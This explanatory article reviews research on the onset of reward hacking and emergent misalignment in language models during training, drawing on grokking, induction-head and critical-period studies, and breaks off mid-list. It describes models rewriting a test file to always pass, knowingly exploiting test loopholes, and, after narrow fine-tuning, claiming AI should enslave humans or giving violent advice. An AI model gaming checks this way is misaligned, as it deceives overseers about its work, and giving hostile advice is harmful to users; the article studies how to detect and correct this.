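# Studying AI misbehaviour at its onset: experiments branched from early training snapshots

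## What is the onset of misbehaviour, and why study a model at that point?

The onset of a misbehaviour in a language model is the first training step at which the behaviour passes a stated threshold, such as cheating in half of the model's answers. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude acquire their behaviour through a very large number of small adjustments, and some of that behaviour is unwanted. A model may learn to fake a passing test, or to give hostile advice to people who asked for help. Researchers mostly examine such habits once they are common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) complain that research on cheating usually begins after the cheating has become visible. Researchers can instead take a saved copy of the model from around the onset, continue training it under changed conditions, and see what difference the change makes.

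### How training proceeds, and what it leaves on disk

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. Training changes the weights in steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of material, works out which small changes to the weights would improve the result on that batch, and makes them. A procedure called the optimiser sets the size and direction of the changes, partly from running averages it keeps of earlier steps.

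Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text and then shape its behaviour, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply prompts and the answers they want, and each training step makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, they supply tasks and a scoring program. The model makes several complete attempts at each task, called rollouts, and the program gives each one a reward. The training step then makes the better-scoring rollouts more probable and the others less probable.

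This difference affects how misbehaviour starts. Fine-tuning data can contain the bad behaviour, or something close to it, from the first step. Under reinforcement learning, the behaviour has to appear in a rollout before reward can strengthen it, so its rate can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that drawing more rollouts per task can bring the onset forward. They suggest this is because a rare form of cheating is more likely to appear and earn its first reward when there are more attempts.

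A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. It is enough to run and test the model, but not to continue the training run exactly. Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, tells readers who want to resume training to save the optimiser's state as well, which often makes the file two to three times larger than the model alone. Hugging Face's *Accelerate documentation* adds the state of the random-number generators and describes a function for skipping data the run has already used. A snapshot is a checkpoint saved with all of this.

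Engineers routinely restart training from a saved state. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, describes a standard response to sudden spikes in the training error, which is to resume from the latest checkpoint. In 40 cases the engineers went back further. Near step 200,500 of the largest model's run, they restarted more than forty times from the same checkpoint and got past the bad stretch only by returning to step 200,000. They threw away the failed continuations because they wanted a healthy run, whereas an onset experiment keeps them to measure how the continuations differ.

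### Two kinds of misbehaviour

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, without doing the task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment that makes reward hacking easy to see. The model has to combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to make a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, a correct answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model writes its expression in one file, and a second file, test.py, checks the arithmetic. But the model can edit both files, so it can rewrite test.py to make the check always return True and collect the reward without doing the arithmetic.

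The example contains two scores. The proxy reward is the flawed score used in training, here whether test.py passes. The true reward measures whether the model really did the task, here whether the expression solves the original puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues compute the true reward separately and keep it out of training. They count a rollout as reward hacking when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. Most realistic tasks don't allow this comparison because the true reward takes too much effort to compute, so much of this research uses toy puzzles and programming exercises. Reward hacking also occurs outside these simplified settings. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching and fixing bad behaviour during development, mentions that partly trained versions of the company's Claude 3.7 model showed signs of reward hacking on code tasks, and that adjustments to the fine-tuning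 only partially removed it.

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. ("Misaligned" describes behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.) In the best-known case, described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some answers it asserted that AI should enslave humans, and in others it offered violent or illegal advice.

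Training on insecure code does not by itself make a model misaligned. When Betley and colleagues trained on the same code but had the user ask for the vulnerabilities, for example for teaching, the model did not become similarly misaligned. They infer that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content. Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model that was fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance and, when asked for ten quick ways to make money, listed robbing a bank first.

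Reward hacking can itself be the narrow bad example that leads to broad misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, summarise a 2025 Anthropic result in which models that learned to hack rewards in Anthropic's own training environments became broadly misaligned. This does not always happen. The models in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* learned to seek apparent success, but the habit carried over only to tasks like those in training. A training run can therefore have separate onsets of hacking and misalignment, or an onset of hacking alone.

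### The curve, and what a high point on it means

The rate of a misbehaviour typically stays near zero early in training, rises, and then levels off. Beigi and colleagues, for example, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming-contest problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes as the proxy reward. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on those tests and under 10% on the complete ones. The hack rate reached 25% near step 164, held there for two evaluations in a row, and then climbed towards a plateau of about 65%. Over the whole run, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, which would have looked like steady improvement to anyone watching only the training score, but the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

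Step 164 is the onset under that rule. Deng and colleagues put the onset at the first step where at least half of the rollouts hack. Beigi and colleagues' model had a hacking rate of about 40% at step 180, so this stricter threshold would put its onset later. An onset step can't be interpreted without its threshold, and choosing the threshold is itself a problem. Saturation is when the rate has levelled off near its maximum, which need not be high.

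Some models never follow the curve. Of eight models that Khalifa and colleagues put straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to hack. The team then fine-tuned the models that had resisted on about 15,600 worked solutions, 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks, before putting them through reinforcement learning. Two of these then reached peak hacking rates of 80–90%, but Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. The timing of the onset is also determined partly by chance. Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs and found that the onset moved substantially even between runs that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

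Entrenchment, meaning a behaviour's resistance to correction, is separate from how often the behaviour occurs, and can only be measured by attempting a correction. OpenAI took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. Thirty steps, or 120 examples, reduced its misaligned answers to 0%. Beigi and colleagues switched their model to the true reward at step 180, and the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. Neither behaviour was very resistant to correction, but the second model's hack rate was still rising when the reward was switched, so that result doesn't show how resistant the behaviour would be at saturation.

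A low rate of hacking can also be misleading. When Beigi and colleagues restored the flawed reward after 80 steps of correction, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with the 164 steps it took originally.

### The method and the claims it has to test

Researchers save snapshots at intervals along the original training run, called the trunk run. They then start two or more continuations, or branches, from a snapshot taken around the onset. They leave one branch unchanged as a control and alter exactly one thing in another, such as the reward. Finally, they make the same alteration from a snapshot taken at saturation, again with a control, and compare the two effects.

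People who favour studying models at onset tend to rely on three claims, any one of which could be true even if the other two are false.

*Early correction is easier.* The most direct support comes from *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026), which studied a model that had learned a shortcut around the video in its input. The same penalty, applied for the same number of steps, reduced the score for this shortcut to 0.60 when it started before onset and to roughly 0.74–0.78 when it started at onset. When it started after the habit had consolidated, it left the score between about 0.78 and 0.88. OpenAI's thirty-step repair suggests a limit to the claim, since correcting earlier can save little when the repair is already that short. Anthropic's essay proposes that developers who find signs of misalignment should rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again, and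 how far is necessary depends on whether early correction is easier.

*Early checkpoints can show causes of misbehaviour that are hard to see in the late model.* One loophole in Beigi and colleagues' tests let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. At step 40, the model's written reasoning described this trick as a legitimate way to ensure equality. At step 140, the reasoning stated that the trick did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it anyway. Over a fixed set of hacks, the share that the reasoning treated as correct solutions fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200. A researcher who had only the late model would probably conclude that the habit was deliberate cheating from the start. The earlier checkpoints suggest that it began as something closer to a mistake that training rewarded. This is only a lead, because written reasoning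 is an imperfect guide to what a model computes.

*Early findings hold for late models.* If this assumption is wrong, a remedy developed at onset may be useless on the deployed model. The change in reasoning just described is a reason to doubt it, because a correction that works on a mistaken belief about the task might do nothing once the failure is already acknowledged in the model's reasoning. Early signs can also appear without worse behaviour following. *Emergent Misalignment*, an abstract from the 2026 ICLR conference, tracks a 7-billion-parameter model through fine-tuning on flawed data. With medical data, invented facts became common some 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious answers did. With mathematical data, the model invented facts but did not go on to give malicious answers.

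The last two claims are in tension. An early model that differs more from a late one may reveal more about the origins of misbehaviour, but there is also less reason to expect findings from it to carry over.

### The case for studying saturated models

Misbehaviour is rare early in training. The default batch in Deng and colleagues' runs held 256 rollouts. If one rollout in a thousand is a hack, a batch of that size contains a hack about a quarter of the time. At the rate where hacking levelled off in Beigi and colleagues' runs, it would contain around 166. The research group EleutherAI tried to address this scarcity by prompting a model with reasoning that makes exploits more likely, then correcting the estimated exploit rate for the effect of the prompting. Early in training, the method still underestimated the absolute rate by orders of magnitude. Even studies of onset rely on later models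 for examples. To find the patterns of internal activity that go with exploit reasoning, Beigi and colleagues used the model at step 200, where clear examples were most abundant, and then looked for the same patterns in earlier checkpoints.

The model's early states may also be unavailable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reconstruct intermediate checkpoints of a GPT-4o fine-tuning run by feeding in the data one portion at a time. Small portions produced no measurable change, and large ones skipped past the transition. Outside researchers often can't get the early states of commercial models. Developers may face a similar problem if misbehaviour is first discovered after release, a possibility Anthropic plans for in its essay through continued monitoring. By then the behaviour may have plateaued months earlier, and whoever has to deal with it needs to know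 what works on a model at that stage.

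## What do studies of sudden learning and critical periods lead us to expect?

The idea of studying a misbehaviour at its onset comes from earlier research on neural networks, the family of trainable functions that includes language models. Studies of sudden learning found that some networks' behaviour changed abruptly after a long period in which only their internal workings changed. Studies of critical periods found that the same treatment can have a lasting effect early in training and almost none later. Safety researchers have since taken up both ideas. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying a model's internal mechanisms, has a chapter on how models learn, with sections on internal precursors, forecasting and intervention during training. However, most of the original evidence concerns useful abilities in small networks.

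### A jump long after memorisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in the gaps in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps round at the end, as hours do on a clock. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol that carried no information about the number's size. They trained the network on half of the equations and tested it on the rest. The network was a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights, a small version of the design behind today's language models.

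The network answered nearly all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. On the held-out equations, it had very little success before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this late jump grokking. Someone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have had good reason to think that the network had memorised its examples and would never do more. The loss on the held-out equations, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answers, had even been rising since about step 100.

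The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. The researchers also trained on 25–30% of the entries in a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, and found that removing 1% of the data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out equations rose closer together in time.

Later work suggests that grokking is a product of particular conditions more than a general law of learning. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks like those where it first appeared. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and other methods that don't use neural networks. We should therefore not expect every behaviour to show a long delay followed by a jump.

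### Progress that the accuracy curve hides

The accuracy curve leaves open whether the network was getting anywhere during the flat stretch. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, settled this for addition modulo 113 by working out what the finished network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It does the sum by rotation:

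1. It turns each input *a* into a position on a circle, given by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* is 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* sets the frequency.
2. It combines the two inputs with a school identity, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every candidate answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

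A single frequency would separate the right answer poorly from the wrong ones, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network adds up waves at five frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer. To check this, Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any of the five raised the loss a lot, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%.

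They then turned the deletions into two measures that they could apply to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies, and so shows how well the rotation method works by itself. Excluded loss removes only those five and tests the network on its training examples, which shows how well it can do without the method. The two measures divide the run into three phases:

- **Memorisation, epochs 0 to 1,400.** (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) Training loss falls, and excluded loss falls with it, so the network is succeeding on its training examples without the rotation method.
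- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Training loss and test loss both stay flat. But excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, which means that the network is gradually shifting to the rotation method.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The memorised solution fades, and test loss suddenly drops.

The general method was therefore present for thousands of epochs before the test scores reflected it. Nanda and colleagues attribute the shift to weight decay, a standard part of training that steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions with smaller ones. Their networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, meaning a technique that discourages a network from merely fitting its examples. That requirement isn't universal, since Power and colleagues' division run grokked without weight decay.

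This is the strongest demonstration that a visible jump can have a gradual, measurable history, but it relied on hindsight, because restricted and excluded loss both depend on knowing the five frequencies, which the researchers got from the finished network. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come. Such measures don't transfer easily to other cases either. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that grokking in addition goes with a fall in the number of dominant frequencies, while multiplication calls for a different measure, based on whether the waves are weighted towards sines or cosines. Experiments reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that changing the training settings can lead a network to a different circuit even for addition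 alone. Chance may also play a part. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the emergence of the frequencies by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network with lucky random starting values come to dominate the rest.

### Induction heads: a sudden change in language models

The best-known case of sudden learning in language models comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which followed 34 transformers through training. Transformers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the current one. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text already contains "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more probable after the next "Mrs". The induction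 head relies on another head, in a different layer, that attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head searches those records for the current token.

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured this by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form an ordinary induction head, showed neither change.

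To test whether the link was more than coincidence, the researchers changed the model design so that a single head could use information about the previous token. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before. When the researchers removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this removal experiment on the largest models, for which they had only about 15 checkpoints, so few that two changes can easily seem simultaneous.

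The new mechanism also caused new errors. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". A change that improves average prediction can make particular outputs worse, which matters if those outputs are the dangerous ones.

Follow-up studies have supported the link in small models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) summarised the training of a small transformer in 19 numbers. Three of them made up the induction head, and the head emerged slightly sooner when the researchers let only those three change. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found that induction heads coincided with a sudden drop in loss. Cutting the first-layer heads' direct connection to the output lowered the finished model's accuracy by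 only 0.01 of a percentage point, but at earlier checkpoints those connections had helped reduce the loss. A component that matters at an early checkpoint may therefore contribute almost nothing to the same behaviour later, which is a reason to doubt that early findings always hold for late models.

### Damage that later training does not repair

None of this shows that early intervention works better. That expectation comes from biology, where a critical period is a stage of development during which a temporary deprivation does permanent harm. Kittens that cannot see through one eye early in life may never gain normal sight in it. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) looked for the same effect in a network that classifies small photographs.

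They imitated a cataract by shrinking each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again, which destroys the fine detail. After a set number of epochs, they restored the sharp images and trained for 160 more, as many as they gave a control network that never saw blurred images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error was up to three times the control's. They also tried a 40-epoch blur at different points in training. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still climbing quickly, and little or none when it began late.

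The kind of damage also mattered. Temporarily turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels caused no lasting harm, and the network recovered quickly. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. The researchers think this is because noise contains no information about real images, whereas a network trained on blurred images wrongly learns that images have no fine structure.

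They also tracked Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the network's output depends on its weights. It rose steeply and then declined, as did sensitivity to the blur. A network that got sharp images early enough shifted its reliance from the top layer back to the middle layers, which handle detail, but a network that got them late did not.

### The same treatment at different times

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, tested whether the timing of a helpful treatment, regularisation, also matters. They trained image classifiers for 200 epochs and varied only when regularisation was applied. Switching weight decay off after about epoch 100 did not reduce final accuracy. Leaving it off until epoch 50 raised the final error from 5% to 7%, even though the network trained with it for the rest of the run. They also applied weight decay for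 a single window of 50 epochs. This improved accuracy by 1.92 percentage points when the window opened at epoch 0, 1.39 points at epoch 25 and 0.24 points at epoch 50.

The weights still moved substantially after a late start, but this didn't improve performance on new images. That suggests the network had not become stuck by then. Timing mattered much less for data augmentation (adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training images), which had roughly the same effect throughout training.

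Of the older experiments, this one has the design closest to a comparison of early and late correction of the same fault, because it applies the same remedy at different points in training. It also shows that a result for one remedy need not hold for another.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, and tracked when its attention heads began to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between an adjective and its noun. This structure appeared abruptly in all three seeds, and the model's scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, rose sharply only afterwards. Because sharp jumps can be artefacts of the metric, the researchers also used continuous measures, and the jumps remained.

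To test whether the structure mattered, they added a penalty to the loss that discouraged attention between grammatically related words. They varied how long the penalty applied, and in one condition reversed it to reward that attention. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks.

| Treatment of the structure | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE score | BLiMP score |
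|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Bonus throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Permanently suppressing the structure harmed the model's grammar, so the model was relying on it. Suppressing it briefly slightly improved the loss, but this advantage was no longer significant in longer runs.

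Intermediate lengths of suppression gave more surprising results. Under constant suppression, the model began to adopt an alternative strategy at about step 6,000. When the researchers lifted the penalty well before that point, the grammatical structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual. When they lifted it well afterwards, the structure never rose sharply, though the damage to overall quality was limited. The models did worst on every measure when the penalty ended while the alternative strategy was taking hold. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are fragile during a breakthrough, and that a change in training conditions at that point can do damage that may last.

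### A deadline for learning?

The boldest recent claim about timing is in *The Kinetics of Training* (2026). Dong, an independent researcher, trained small models from the public Pythia family on plain text, then switched to a mixture with many repeated passages, which causes induction heads to form. When the switch was immediate, the heads formed after 506 steps on average. They took 1,108 steps after a 600-step wait and 1,115 after a 1,200-step wait. After a 3,600-step wait, they did not form within 4,400 further steps. Loss on held-out text fell smoothly throughout the waiting period, so the usual monitoring curve showed no warning sign.

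Dong's explanation is that attention heads become committed to other patterns while the model waits, which leaves too few free to form the new circuit. The best evidence comes from six models that had waited too long. All six learned the ability after Dong reset only the weights that determine where each head attends, but none did after Dong reset the weights that determine what the heads copy. The deadline also depends on the strength of the training signal, since a richer mixture could rescue such a model. The ability returned in both runs where repeated passages made up at least 72% of the material, and in neither run at 60–69%.

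This evidence comes from one paper by one author, and from few runs. The main delay figures come from five runs each, and some other comparisons from two or three. The delay also did not grow steadily with waiting. It doubled with the first 600 steps of waiting and hardly changed with the next 600, and after longer waits learning failed. The deadline was later in larger models, moving from about 3,200 steps in a model with 70 million weights to more than 8,000 in one with 410 million, so it may have little practical importance in models thousands of times larger. Dong also predicted how the deadline would depend on the number of heads, but withdrew the prediction after an assumption behind it missed the measurements by a factor of about 1,500. However, a few runs with a billion-weight model from another family, OLMo, also showed a longer delay after waiting. Until other researchers repeat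 the experiment, the deadline is best treated as a hypothesis with some promising evidence.

### Which expectations carry over to misbehaviour

Olsson and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both say that reward hacking might emerge abruptly. As evidence, Nanda and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, which concerns jumps between models of different sizes rather than between steps of a single training run. Most of the networks discussed here also started from random weights and were learning a new ability, whereas misbehaviour usually appears in a model that has finished its initial training on text and can already write code or give advice. Under reinforcement learning, the reward also directly favours the misbehaviour.

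The safest expectation to carry over from these studies is that ordinary training curves can hide an important change. This doesn't depend on any particular mechanism, only on an average being able to stay flat or improve while something underneath it changes. In Beigi and colleagues' coding model, for example, the score on the flawed tests rose while real success collapsed.

We have less reason to infer hidden preparation. In grokking, a circuit was growing unseen during the flat stretch. Under reinforcement learning, a flat stretch followed by a jump can arise with nothing hidden, because a model that rarely cheats is rarely rewarded for cheating. A simple example is a model with one adjustable number, θ, that cheats with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Cheating earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns a smaller reward, *r*. The average reward is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*, and its slope with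 respect to θ is (1 − *r*)*p*(1 − *p*). If each training step moves θ in proportion to that slope, *p* grows at a rate proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)². Growth at *p* = 0.001 is about 60,000 times slower than at *p* = 0.5. Real training programs rescale their updates, so the exact ratio is only illustrative. Still, the shape of the curve alone is no evidence of a precursor, so researchers have to look for precursors of reward hacking directly.

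We can reasonably expect the effect of a correction to depend on when it begins, as the video-language experiment described earlier found for a learned shortcut. But weight decay and data augmentation behaved very differently in the same networks, so we need separate evidence on which corrections depend on timing, and how strongly. The critical-period results give a reason to expect timing to have only a small effect. Blur did lasting harm by interfering with the basic features that a network builds early on, while upside-down images and shuffled labels left those features intact and did no lasting harm. Fine-tuning a capable model on bad examples may be more like shuffling labels, because it mostly changes how the model uses what it has already learned. OpenAI repaired a misaligned model in thirty steps, which fits this interpretation, though one case can't establish it.

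The analogy is weakest for entrenchment. Achille and colleagues and Dong studied networks that failed to gain an ability late in training, whereas an entrenched misbehaviour is one that a model fails to lose, and the first doesn't necessarily imply the second. In a separate toy task, Dong let a circuit form and then reduced the share of training material that exercised it. None of eight circuits survived when that material was removed entirely, and performance was back at chance within 200 steps, but all eight survived when the share was 2%. If reward hacking behaves similarly, a habit's persistence may depend less on its age than on whether a few hacks still earn reward after the correction.

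Chen and colleagues' result raises the possibility that the moment of transition is the worst time to change anything, so earlier may not always be better. They lifted a penalty and measured general quality, so the finding may not apply to corrections of misbehaviour. To detect such an effect, an experiment would need a snapshot from well before the onset, as well as snapshots at onset and saturation.

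## How can one tell when a misbehaviour has begun?

To start an experiment at the onset of a misbehaviour, researchers need to know the training step at which it began, and they can't read this from a training log. They work it out by sampling answers at each step, using a detector to decide which answers count, and applying a threshold. Changing the sample, the detector or the threshold can move the estimated onset by dozens of steps in the same run, and sometimes by more than a hundred.

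### Where to set the threshold

Deng and colleagues chose their 50% threshold because they want to know when hacking becomes dominant. Beigi and colleagues use a threshold of 25% at two evaluations in a row, which picks out an earlier stage.

The gap between two such rules depends on how fast the rate climbs. In an idealised run, a model hacks in 0.1% of its answers at the start, and the log-odds of hacking rise by 0.1 at every step. (For a rate *p*, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).) At step *t* the log-odds are −6.91 + 0.1*t*, so the rate is 1/(1 + e^(6.91 − 0.1*t*)). The rate passes 2% near step 30, 25% near step 58, 50% near step 69 and 95% near step 99.

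A sharp bend in the rate of hacking is weak evidence that anything sudden happened. In this run, the log-odds of hacking rise by the same amount at every step, yet the rate gains only about 2 percentage points in the first 30 steps and 50 points in the 22 steps after step 58. Checkpoints saved every 50 steps would show a rate of 13% at step 50 and 96% at step 100. While hacking is rare, each step multiplies the rate by about 1.1, so it doubles about every seven steps. On a chart that runs to 100%, a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% is invisible, while a doubling from 25% to 50% takes up a quarter of the scale.

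Real runs may not be this steady. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of reward hacking that also tracks behaviour in log-odds, but it learns from real runs how far the log-odds move at each step. In the simple model of reward given earlier, the log-odds accelerate at first, which would make the take-off look even sharper.

A threshold also needs a rule for runs that never reach it. Deng and colleagues give such runs an onset equal to the last step of training. This keeps them in the comparison, but a median onset at the last step then means that most runs never reached the threshold.

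### What counts as a case

The idealised run also shows how an imperfect detector affects the estimated onset date. The table gives the step at which the measured rate would pass each threshold.

| Threshold | Perfect detector | Detector that misses half of the hacks | Detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 37 | 23 |
| 25% | 58 | 69 | 58 |
| 50% | 69 | never | 69 |
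| 95% | 99 | never | 98 |

False alarms are most harmful when the threshold is low, because they can outnumber the real cases, but as the threshold rises, missed cases matter more and can hide the onset altogether.

Even with a detector that makes no mistakes, the date of onset depends on how misbehaviour is defined. Beigi and colleagues count only hacks that work. They put programs that pass the flawed tests but score between 10% and 80% on the complete ones into a separate class, which they call narrow-honest. This class grows before outright hacking takes over, so counting it as hacking would give an earlier onset, but might also mislabel honest programs that are merely incomplete.

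Deng and colleagues count attempts as well as successes in their main environment, where a model can write its own version of the function that tests its code. They label the answer a hack if that function accepts a dummy solution, rejects a correct one, or is strictly weaker than the real tests. The label applies even if the attempt earns no reward or the code turns out to be correct. In their other environment, the model can see a few example tests and may memorise the answers. The label there is much narrower and requires the code to pass every visible example and fail every hidden test. A half-right program that happens to fit the examples doesn't count. The same hack rate therefore describes different behaviour in the two environments.

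### How many answers to check

If a model hacks at a true rate *p*, the chance of finding no hacks in *n* independent rollouts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 1%, a batch of 256 rollouts contains no hacks about 8% of the time.

That figure is too optimistic for real training, because rollouts in a batch are not independent. Deng and colleagues' default batch consists of 16 attempts at each of 16 problems, and some problems are more likely to elicit hacking than others. Suppose the model hacks in 10% of its attempts at a tenth of the problems, and never on the rest. The overall rate is still 1%, but the chance that a batch contains no hack rises to about 26%.

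If 400 independent answers contain no hacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, because a model with that rate would produce such a result 5% of the time. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a hack. In the idealised run, the rate takes 20 steps to reach 0.75%, so a check of 400 answers per step could easily miss the first fifth of the climb.

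Small samples can also make an onset appear too early. Suppose a run stays at a true rate of 20% for 40 evaluations, each of 256 independent answers. At each evaluation, the measured rate has about a 3% chance of reaching 25% or more. The run has roughly a 70% chance of crossing the 25% line at least once, but only about a 3% chance of crossing it at two evaluations in a row. This is why it helps to use a rule like Beigi and colleagues', which ignores a single high reading.

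### When the measure creates the jump

Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew larger, and researchers have argued at length about whether these jumps were real changes in the models or products of how they were measured. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

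A steady improvement can look like a take-off when a test gives credit only for fully correct answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *q*. Its score on answers of *L* tokens will then be roughly *q*^*L*. As *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in equal steps, the score for a five-token answer goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 0.5.

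Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct each one, instead of by exact accuracy, the jumps disappeared and progress was smooth. When they kept exact accuracy but used more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, they found that over 92% of the sudden abilities others had reported appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures. Finally, they deliberately produced a jump in image networks whose errors shrank smoothly with size. They counted an image as reconstructed only if its error fell below a cutoff, which made the ability to reconstruct images seem to appear suddenly.

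A hacking rate is also an all-or-nothing measure. For example, the always-equal object in Beigi and colleagues' study works only if the model defines it correctly, returns it in the right place and produces a program that runs. A model that slowly improved at each of these steps could show a sudden rise in complete hacks.

This objection applies only to inferring from a sudden change in behaviour that something inside the model must also have changed abruptly. If working hacks go from 2% to 50% of answers within 40 steps, the model's behaviour has changed, and its developers need to know that whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that some sudden abilities may be genuine.

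### What would show that a jump is real

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by testing checkpoints of three models on exam questions with continuous measures. Even on these measures, the probability that the models gave to the right option stayed at the level of guessing until their general training loss fell to about 2.2. Performance then climbed gradually. The improvement therefore had a definite starting point, which is enough to date an onset, even though there was no sudden jump.

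*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers stronger evidence for a sudden change. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tested small public models on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, and several attention heads changed their patterns in the same interval. They then gave up to 16 heads in the earlier checkpoint the attention patterns from the later one. This recovered most of the gain, which ties the jump to a particular internal change. However, the checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart, so the change may have taken several hundred steps.

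The textbook-like *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends four checks on any claim of sudden emergence: whether it survives a change of metric, of test subset and of prompt, and whether a mechanism accounts for it. They translate readily to hacking:

- **Metric.** Researchers can track the probability that successive checkpoints give to a fixed set of hacking answers, as well as counting hacks. Plotting the rate as log-odds also helps, since the idealised run then becomes a straight line.
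- **Subset.** They can plot each task and each loophole separately, in case one easy loophole produces the whole jump.
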